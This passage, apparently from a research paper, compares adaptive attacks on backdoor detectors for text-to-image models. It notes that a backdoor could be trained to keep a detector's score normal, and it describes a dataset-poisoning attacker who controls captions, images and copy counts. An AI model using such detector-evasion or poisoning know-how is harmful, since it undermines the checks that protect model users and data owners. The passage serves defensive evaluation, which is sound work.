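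These tests differ in strength. IBA's penalty directly targeted what T2IShield measures, as the owner's search did with CEAT2I. The attack on Dynamic Attention Analysis only left one token out of an edit. A stronger version would train the backdoor to keep the detector's score in the normal range, so the small drop in AUROC is weak evidence that the detector would resist a determined attacker.

Someone who only plants files in another person's dataset can't use many of the countermeasures, but can still choose the captions, the pictures and the number of copies. Among the tests against hidden marks in training samples, only those for CEAT2I and LightShed limit the opponent in this way.
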